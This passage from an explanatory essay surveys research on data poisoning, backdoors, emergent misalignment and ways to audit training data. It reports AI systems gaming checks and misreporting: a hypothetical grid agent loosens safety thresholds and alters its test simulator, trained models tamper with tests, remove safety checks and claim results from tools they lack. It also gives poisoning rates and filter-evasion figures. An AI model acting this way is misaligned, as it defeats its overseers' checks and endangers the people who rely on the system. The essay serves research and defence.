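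These figures come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose. When the documents instead imitated conversations, as those of Zhang and colleagues did, the 92.7% fell to 3.2% and the 10.5% to zero. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learned pattern of replies but doesn't correct a belief. If so, the failure of the attack on safety training may not be very reassuring. Safety training directly opposed that attack, while the clean training here taught the agent to use commands and did nothing to discourage this one.

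All three models were trained on the same corpus, so they saw the same number and the same share of planted documents. The results therefore show that model size mattered in this setting, but not whether the number or the share decides success. The team also varied the amount of poison for the largest model, with the rare string as the trigger, but this changed the number and the share together. The score was 20.0% at a poison share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The team attributes the rise at the lowest share to noise, since each figure comes from a single run.

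At 0.0005%, the corpus contained 2,500 planted documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more planted text than in the 250-document experiment. That amount reliably taught models to produce gibberish. Here, after post-training, it produced the command on about 14 prompts in 1,000, even with 32 tries at each. The number that an attacker needs evidently depends a great deal on the behaviour and on what the developer does next. (Hu and colleagues describe the backdoors of Souly and colleagues as surviving fine-tuning and DPO, but that experiment did not test them.)

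### False claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants to mislead everyone can't rely on a trigger, and has to compete with the honest text on the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this with medical misinformation in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. In one experiment, one million tokens of vaccine misinformation in a corpus of 100 billion increased harmful output by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for about $5. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks.

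The increase is modest, but it affects anyone who asks about the subject, and the usual tests did not detect it. (Fine-tuning on narrow bad data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which is a different danger.)

The experiments by Graf and colleagues are more reassuring about finished chatbots. They planted text that favoured particular companies, and fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of its effect. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% planted text in its training data, the increase in preference for those companies fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6, which is less than two of the 60 test questions. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

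### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing small amounts of harmful material, and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), one of their results was that a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Results from the pretraining experiments are more mixed, partly because those experiments held different things constant.

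| Experiment | Parameters | The same at every size | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Type of fine-tuning data | More vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | The whole corpus | More vulnerable |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 billion | The whole corpus | More vulnerable to prompt-repeating, with no clear pattern otherwise |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Number of planted documents | About equally vulnerable |
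| Graf and colleagues | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | Share of planted text | Less affected after clean fine-tuning |

Larger models learn more from each example, so they should absorb poison faster. They should also absorb later clean data faster, which may be why the larger models of Graf and colleagues lost more of the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite, perhaps because their clean data was unrelated to what they had planted. Bowen and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data itself, so no later stage of clean training could undo the effect. Nobody has published a test of this kind on a model trained from scratch at the scale of the largest commercial systems.

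### How much do filters help?

Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues all put their planted documents straight into the finished corpus. A real attacker has to get past the crawler and the filters first, and critics argue that this makes poisoning much harder than it was in the experiments. Anthropic partly agrees. It thinks attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a corpus, rather than by the number of documents required. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model.

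At the survival rates in the comment experiment, an attacker who tried pages at random would need to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents into the corpus. One who posted only on pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful comments. But Graf and colleagues used comments that averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. If total text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need around 200,000 comments. That would be a serious spam campaign, but automated posting makes it conceivable.

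The filters in that experiment would have discarded most of the poisoned pages even without the poison. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference because it compared whole documents, and pages with the same planted comment still differed in the rest of their text.

Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text might catch the gibberish in their simplest attack, the one that survived at 0.001%, but that the prompt-repeating and false-preference documents would pass most filters because they are written in normal English. Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the planted text, as some developers do with web pages before training. This removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. The best evidence that a small number of documents is enough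 therefore comes from gibberish, the kind of poison that is easiest to filter out.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to check more thoroughly, but the checks can still miss poisoned examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on mathematics data with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Three anomaly detectors and a language model judge searched for the poisoned examples, but most configurations found none, because the examples resembled ordinary questions and answers. Spot checks are no better at finding rare documents, since a random sample of a huge corpus will almost never include one of 250 poisoned documents.

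### Attempts outside the laboratory

Several groups have tried to influence AI models by planting material. The largest known effort may be the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate in tests of four chatbots. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered.

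Neither audit can show that the network poisoned anyone's training data, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat a page that was never in their training corpus. This is still a problem for users, but fixing it requires better selection of search results rather than cleaner training text.

Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures slightly so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong thing. In lab tests, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) needed fewer than 100 altered images to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a particular prompt. They released the tool in January 2024 and many artists downloaded it, but its effect on commercial generators is unknown. The results are also weak evidence about language models, which learn from text.

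Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, tries to corrupt language models by asking website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty material, mostly computer code with subtle errors. *The Register* reported that the organisers, who were anonymous but said they worked in the AI industry, drew on Anthropic's research into poisoning. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect on any model.

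The 250-document result gives the campaign only limited support, because those documents all taught the same link between one trigger and one behaviour. Code with many different mistakes teaches no single link, and it competes with a huge amount of working code. It would probably cause a general loss of quality that depends on the share of bad data. To make up even 0.01% of a corpus the size of the K2 Team's, the campaign would have to get 1.5 billion tokens past the filters. The campaign also recruits in public, so developers can look for its material and block the sites that serve it. Any later campaign that copies the method will have the same two problems.

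## Can bad data make a system dangerous, not just less accurate?

An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this a *mistake*. They think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, handles mistakes fairly well. They use *misalignment* for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, although their "knowingly" includes a bias that training has made instinctive.

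Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a worse failure on the same sort of grid. A utility rewards a coding agent for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A less skilled agent would have been safer, because getting a code change accepted takes skill.

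Bad data can cause both kinds of failure. The first is more obvious, since a model trained on wrong maintenance records will overload lines.

### Why competence can be the problem

Marklund and colleagues state the argument mathematically. The designer's true preferences are a function $r^*$ that gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. Nobody can write such a function down in full, so the agent optimises a proxy $\hat r$, which may be a reward model trained on comparisons. The agent understands its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. They call this kind of objective *consequentialist* because it scores only the outcome, not how the agent got there.

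Marklund and colleagues then compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it will just fall over. The best average true score available to a plan chosen in such ignorance is the *contemporary value*, $V_0$. If the robot is instead extremely competent, but its reward function is an untrained network that gives arbitrary scores to camera images, it will rearrange the world to produce whatever images score highest. The best average true score from optimising a reward chosen in ignorance is the *primordial value*, $\bar V$. They expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and far below $V_0$, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

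The gap between $V_0$ and $\bar V$ is an assumption about the world, though a reasonable one. The threshold for "catastrophic" also matters, because if it is near $V_0$, a result slightly worse than doing nothing would qualify.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain enough information about the true preferences. The measure is mutual information, $I(r^*;\hat r)$, which counts the bits that the proxy carries about $r^*$. The main theorem is

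$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\right).$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true score when the agent optimises the uninformed reward. The attainability $p$ of an outcome is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged across the environments the agent might face. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

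A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, that the agent can reach any given outcome in one environment in a million, and that the designer wants an acceptable result nine times in ten. The outcomes are divided into a million groups, and the environment determines which one the agent can reach. The designer fixes the proxy before knowing which group that will be, so about nine groups in ten must have an acceptable top-scoring outcome. This takes an average of at least 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits in total.

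A rater's choice between two responses carries at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million perfect comparisons. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, each one carries at most 0.12 bits, and the minimum rises to about 72 million. The theorem doesn't cover hostile raters, who could do more harm than a shortage of information by steering the proxy towards an outcome they choose.

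Making acceptable outcomes a million times rarer would only about triple the number of bits the designer needs, while making each outcome a thousand times harder to reach would multiply it by a thousand. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need a list of millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte estimate seems too pessimistic, because by their own formula the designer only has to pick out some acceptable outcome, which can take far fewer bits than describing one exactly.

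An agent with limited capability doesn't face this problem and can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better than $V_0$. The proof assumes the uninformed plans differ somewhat in quality once the environment is known. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Raising the pressure is like weakening the KL penalty in RLHF, and the law fits Aouad and colleagues' rule that the divergence budget should grow with the data. But the proof shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A developer whose proxy comes from planted ratings might do worse than $V_0$ at every level of pressure.

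### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Real developers revise their objectives, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer could do better by giving feedback as the agent acts, or by having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. But revision helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and the agent in their example has altered the simulator that would have revealed it.

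They also assume that the objective scores only outcomes. This isn't true of a system trained to imitate human actions, or of an objective that directly penalises dangerous steps. They answer that people want very capable systems precisely because such systems might do things nobody knows how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing the cure, but can't show it what to do. This is a good reason to expect developers to use outcome-based rewards, but it doesn't rule out combining them with rules about actions.

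The agent in the theorem also finds the plan that exactly maximises its proxy, whereas developers usually stop training early and release a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is not explicitly optimising anything after release, and they leave open whether it might behave as if it were. They say in their abstract that the results cover any objective from today's industrial development pipelines. The results do cover those objectives, but the theorem doesn't show that today's systems pursue them hard enough to be dangerous.

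The most doubtful assumption is that the true score of one outcome gives no information about the score of any other, since people and reward models both generalise. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same score. The result then depends on how easily the agent can reach a cluster. They argue that clusters are about as hard to reach as single outcomes, but this relies on similar outcomes being reachable in exactly the same environments. A broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody tampered with the safety settings" is surely reachable in most environments. If every cluster were reachable half the time, the example above would need 17 bits instead of 8.5 million.

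So the theorem describes a real mechanism, but it does not establish how much data a safe objective needs. That depends on how well a proxy generalises from the cases people have judged to the strange ones a capable agent would find, and planted data can make the proxy generalise badly.

### Narrow lessons, broad changes

Experiments have shown that generalisation can go wrong even in existing models that lack extreme capability. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

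The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the same insecure code appeared as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

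In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in every subject, but not after training on the correct ones. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money fast, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot by eye, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

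Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Bad advice about cars is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character, so fine-tuning on it strengthens that character, including its other habits. They found a pattern of internal activity that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening the feature made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

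Nadaf tested a similar idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. He gave the model identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. When he removed this difference throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

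This is strong causal evidence for one model, but the removal isn't a practical fix yet because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original control. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the classroom version. The effect of apparent purpose may not carry over to smaller models.

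### Is it misalignment or just damage?

Fine-tuning can lead a model to give harmful answers by making it incoherent or forgetful, so researchers need to distinguish this damage from a change in what the model tends to do. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded questions on the training data's subject, discarded incoherent answers and measured general ability separately. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models hardly changed.

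Each change is a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If a model misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning, a change of 0.5 takes it to 60%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
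| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Domingues and colleagues point out that Ministral's result may partly reflect lost ability. Gemma-4-31B is more worrying in one way because it stayed coherent and capable while becoming more deceptive. However, the models already had deception rates of 46% to 70% before fine-tuning. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method could alter only part of that model's unusual architecture. Model size did not predict susceptibility. The team trained each combination only once, so another run might change some rankings.

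How misaligned a model becomes also seems to depend on what it was like before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This might eventually let developers identify vulnerable models in advance.

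### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in datasets of fixed size. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding data. A backdoor needs a far smaller share of bad data, so a hostile contributor who controls only a few records would do better to plant one. Someone who controls a whole fine-tuning dataset, perhaps through a company's fine-tuning service, could cause broad misalignment. Nadaf's results suggest that an attacker could need less bad data by spreading it across subjects, since a fixed amount spread over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than his controls accounted for.

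Careless data looks less dangerous. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors, including vulnerable functions from public code and poor answers to maths questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. But a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and fine-tuning it on ordinary human data raised the rate to as much as three times that.

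An attacker may not need any bad records. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed this in a study that the security writer Bruce Schneier highlighted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). A model they trained to use outdated bird names began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that together matched Hitler's biography. No single detail identified him, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

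They also created what they call an *inductive backdoor*, in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. They trained a model on the Terminator's benevolent goals from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the character's murderous goals from the first film. It had evidently combined the training data with what it already knew about the films. A filter that examines records one at a time would find nothing wrong, although a reviewer who looked at the 90 details together might well guess whom they described.

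### Training against faulty graders

The data in these experiments showed the model what to write, but a faulty grader can also cause broad misalignment in reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance or for insecure code. It became broadly misaligned in many of these subjects. Some of the models called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, because a single number per answer was enough to bring it out.

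Few developers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but graders that miss cheating are common. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that was trained on programming tasks and learned to tamper with the tests that checked its code. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. A second model, trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, almost never did. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

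None of the models that cheated on code gave misaligned answers, such as praise for violence, on the main test. But they did behave worse in ways closer to what they had practised. They were more likely than the honest models to deceive, by confidently answering questions that required tools they didn't have, and to sabotage oversight, by removing safety checks when doing so helped them meet a target such as efficiency.

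Later work found a broader effect. Domingues and colleagues report that reward hacking has induced emergent misalignment both on harmless tasks and in production reinforcement learning, which companies use to build their real models. The production result comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. These findings may differ from Wang and colleagues' results because the teams used different models and tests, and Wang and colleagues' main test counted only malicious or illegal suggestions.

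The obvious fix is a better grader, since the stricter one nearly eliminated cheating. Correcting the model afterwards can also work. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on 140 examples of secure code, after which about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on 140 correct health answers instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though the original problem had nothing to do with health. But some repairs only hide the damage. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a repaired model passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the context resembled its bad training data.

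### What has happened outside experiments?

The GPT-4o update is the clearest case in a released product. Users' ratings may have contributed to the model's flattery, which could harm someone in distress, but the model did not work around its developer's checks.

Cheating has appeared during companies' own development work. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking a critical failure mode of leading systems, and cite a finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed results from tools it could not use. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that reward hacking was partly responsible. In the GPT-4o version trained to answer every request, about half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide in reply to harmless questions about personal problems. Wang and colleagues think this was an unintended result of that training. OpenAI used the model only for internal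 evaluation.

The evidence for the other routes from bad data to danger comes from experiments or theory. Researchers deliberately created the emergent misalignment, the inductive backdoors and the agents that run an attacker's commands. No public investigation appears to have traced broad misalignment in a released model to data that an outsider planted. Marklund and colleagues' prediction of catastrophe is theoretical and concerns agents far more capable than the ones in these experiments.

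### Must a proxy withstand attack before anyone optimises it?

Optimisation can exploit a proxy's errors much as an attacker would, so one response is to require that the proxy first withstand a deliberate attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that strong systems could over-optimise faulty objectives and create a world unlike the one people value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) turns this concern into a training goal by seeking a reward model that resists exploitation by the best policy developers could train on it. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still lack this resistance.

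*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training agents to look for weaknesses in a reward model, then having the user review the failures and add them to the feedback data. It warned that this might require more data than it is practical to collect. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a direct search for such weaknesses in reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. The researchers inserted extra tokens into flawed solutions to competition problems and adjusted those tokens to raise the score as far as possible. Any increase in score is an error, because the reasoning is still wrong.

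*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) avoids relying on a single proxy by training a system to do as well as possible under the least favourable of all the reward functions that correlate with the proxy to a chosen degree. In five simulated environments, this approach had better worst-case results than an existing method. Its guarantee depends on how accurate the chosen correlation is, and a developer whose data contains planted ratings may not know the true correlation.

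A developer can't fully meet the demand. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If their theorem applies, no practical proxy is safe against unlimited optimisation. It makes more sense to require that a proxy withstand somewhat more optimisation than it will actually face.

The case for relying on human correction instead is that developers don't need a perfect proxy if they can see what a system does and fix it. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o within days, and a small amount of good data repaired the misaligned models. Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps, which would let developers test each generation of safety measures before the next arrives. But they would use AI to help people check very powerful systems, because people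 find it hard to supervise a system more capable than they are.

Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope, which includes human correction. The ability to cope is high for a chatbot whose users complain about flattery, and much lower for a grid controller whose operators see passing tests and fewer outages until the blackout. Correction can therefore be enough when people can recognise the failure and undo it. An agent that can do irreversible damage, or alter the evidence its overseers rely on, needs a proxy that has already withstood a serious attack.

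## How can data be checked when nobody can read all of it?

Developers would rather find bad data before they train on it, because people can undo a failure only after someone notices it, but pretraining datasets are too large to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 86,000 years without a break to read the 15.1 trillion tokens on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. Preference datasets are much smaller, but a buyer who asked experts to judge every comparison again would pay for the same work twice.

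### Random audits

Suppose a contributor corrupts a share $f$ of their records and a checker examines $k$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one bad record is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the records are bad, checking 100 at random finds at least one bad record 63% of the time, and checking 300 finds one 95% of the time. Random checks work well against a paid rater, who doesn't know which records the checker will pick and could lose the contract over a single proven lie.

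Reading a random sample works badly on web text. If an attacker has planted 250 documents in a corpus of a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of including one. An even chance would take a sample of 2.8 million documents, or about 23 years of full-time reading at a minute each. If reviewers find nothing bad in 10,000 documents, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300,000 of the billion are bad.

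The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every bad record they see. That is optimistic for preference data, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters only 63% of the time. If the checker can prove only a quarter of the false votes false, the chance of catching the contributor in 100 checks drops from 63% to 22%.

Auditors are more likely to find bad data if they choose where to look. A backdoor depends on records that no honest record contradicts, so auditors might concentrate on rare subjects, odd phrases and contributors who write their own prompts. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate that labels are also much more useful when they come from the region that optimisation favours.

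### Hidden test questions

Developers can also mix questions with known answers, which most guides call gold questions, into a rater's ordinary work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of hidden gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides, so 20 for 400 labels.

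Twenty hidden questions are enough to tell careful raters from random clickers only if the answers are clear. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of them right and the pass mark is 15. The careful rater almost always passes, and someone clicking at random passes 2% of the time. If the questions are ordinary close calls that a careful rater gets right three times in four, no pass mark works well. With a mark of 13, one careful rater in ten fails and one random clicker in eight passes. Bringing both error rates down to 3% would take about 50 such questions.

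Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, reach the same conclusion by studying a rater who responds to incentives. The company pays a base wage and adds a bonus if the rater's estimated commitment passes a test. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of questions $n$. Here the rater chooses how hard to work after seeing the payment rule, and the corresponding rate is only about $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Their theory implies that the hidden questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In trials on Prolific, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell the rater to tick a particular box. The researchers used a reward model to help choose the questions, so a developer who copies the method should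 check that the "certain" answers aren't just the longer ones.

Hidden test questions can favour cheaters if the answers can be found without doing the task. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), online workers compared compressed videos with the originals on a scale where 0 meant no visible difference. One level of compression was so light that viewers should not have noticed it. Workers gave it an average of −1.6 when there were no hidden questions and −1.9 when the researchers screened them with an original set of hidden questions. Some workers had apparently been reading the answers from the details of the video files, so the screening favoured them. A new set that fixed this flaw rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the average rose to −0.09. The remaining workers passed a second group of hidden questions 97.5% of the time.

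If the pool of hidden questions is small, the same ones keep coming up. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can then work together to identify them and answer only those carefully.

Chatbots also weaken hidden questions because, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), pay based on accuracy gives people little reason to make an effort of their own when a reliable AI is available. Suppose a rater earns up to $10 in proportion to their score on the hidden questions. If a chatbot scores 90% and careful work scores 95%, the careful work is worth an extra 50 cents. The paper proposes designing the payments and the choice of items for labelling together. A simpler step would be to use hidden questions that popular chatbots get wrong.

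None of this catches a careful saboteur. Hidden questions test how someone answers the developer's questions, but an attacker planting a backdoor lies only on prompts that contain the trigger, and so could pass every hidden question for months. Only an audit of the records the attacker submitted has a chance of finding the lies.

### A small trusted sample

A developer can also check a few records carefully and use them to judge the rest. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this the *semi-verified* model. In this model, a fraction $\alpha$ of a large dataset is genuine, and the rest can be anything, including data that an attacker designed to hide the truth. The developer also has a few points known to be genuine.

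If half or more of the data is bad, the large dataset alone can't determine the right answer. An attacker could submit a copy of the honest data with its average shifted, and nothing would show which copy was real. But the dataset can still narrow the answer to a short list. Suppose a tenth of the data is honest and so supports the true answer. The dataset can contain only ten separate groups of that size, so the attacker can create at most nine convincing false answers. Bad data that resembles the honest data shifts the answer only slightly, and bad data that differs sharply from it forms a separate group.

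The trusted points then show which group is genuine. The number of trusted points needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among a hundred takes only twice as many as choosing among ten.

For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma$ limits how widely the honest data spreads in any one direction. If a tenth of the data is honest ($\alpha = 0.1$), the error is about $3\sigma$. This is a strong guarantee in data with thousands of dimensions, where a typical honest point may be much farther than that from the average. But an attacker may care about only one direction, such as how favourably raters judge one company, and could still shift the estimate by about $3\sigma$ in that direction.

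Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain an answer as accurate as the developer likes, at least for data with a simple normal distribution. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ (in standard deviations), the list needs about

$$L = \exp\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

candidates, ignoring constants, and the developer needs about $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ trusted points. Neither number depends on how many dimensions the data has, whereas an estimate from trusted points alone needs more of them as the dimensions increase. The catch is computation. They describe an error of 0.01 as achievable in polynomial time, but with a quarter of the data honest, $\log L$ is about 19,000, and the running time is the number of dimensions raised to a power of that order. The result matters for theory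 and won't be cleaning anyone's training data soon.

The theory is more encouraging for ratings. *A Data Prism* considers evaluators who each judge $r$ random items, where the good ones make independent errors at a rate $p$. If the good ones make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, nearly all the right answers can be recovered when

$$r > \log_{2-2p}(1/\alpha).$$

If good evaluators make no errors, four items each are enough as long as more than one evaluator in 16 is good. Four yes/no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, so if only one evaluator in 16 were good, the others could make every set equally common and the data would contain no information. If good evaluators are wrong a quarter of the time, as careful raters of chatbot replies seem to be, they need to judge seven items each. But real raters' errors aren't independent, since many raters prefer long answers. *Semi-Verified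 PAC Learning from the Crowd* extends the approach to training a classifier when most of the crowd is hostile, using a limited number of questions to an expert who is always right.

Methods that weigh crowd ratings against a few checks by a manager also rely on a small trusted sample, as do the joint-training method FLTrust and reward models trained with a few clean labels. The sample protects only what it covers, so a thousand verified prompts won't reveal a backdoor if none contains the trigger.

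### Paying for agreement

When nobody has trusted answers, a developer can still compare contributors with each other. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that reward people based on how their answers relate to other people's. Paying for simple agreement doesn't work, because two raters can collect the full payment by always answering "yes". According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), some early schemes paid more for uninformative answers like these than for honest ones.

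A later rule, called *correlated agreement*, subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. In the version studied by Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, a rater earns 1 for matching a peer on a shared question and loses 1 for matching the peer's answer to a different question. Suppose that the right answers are half yes and half no, and that each rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree on a shared question when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), which makes 0.68. On unrelated questions they agree half the time, so they earn 0.18 each on average. Here is what other behaviour earns:

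| What the two raters do | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every answer | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both copy the same chatbot | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

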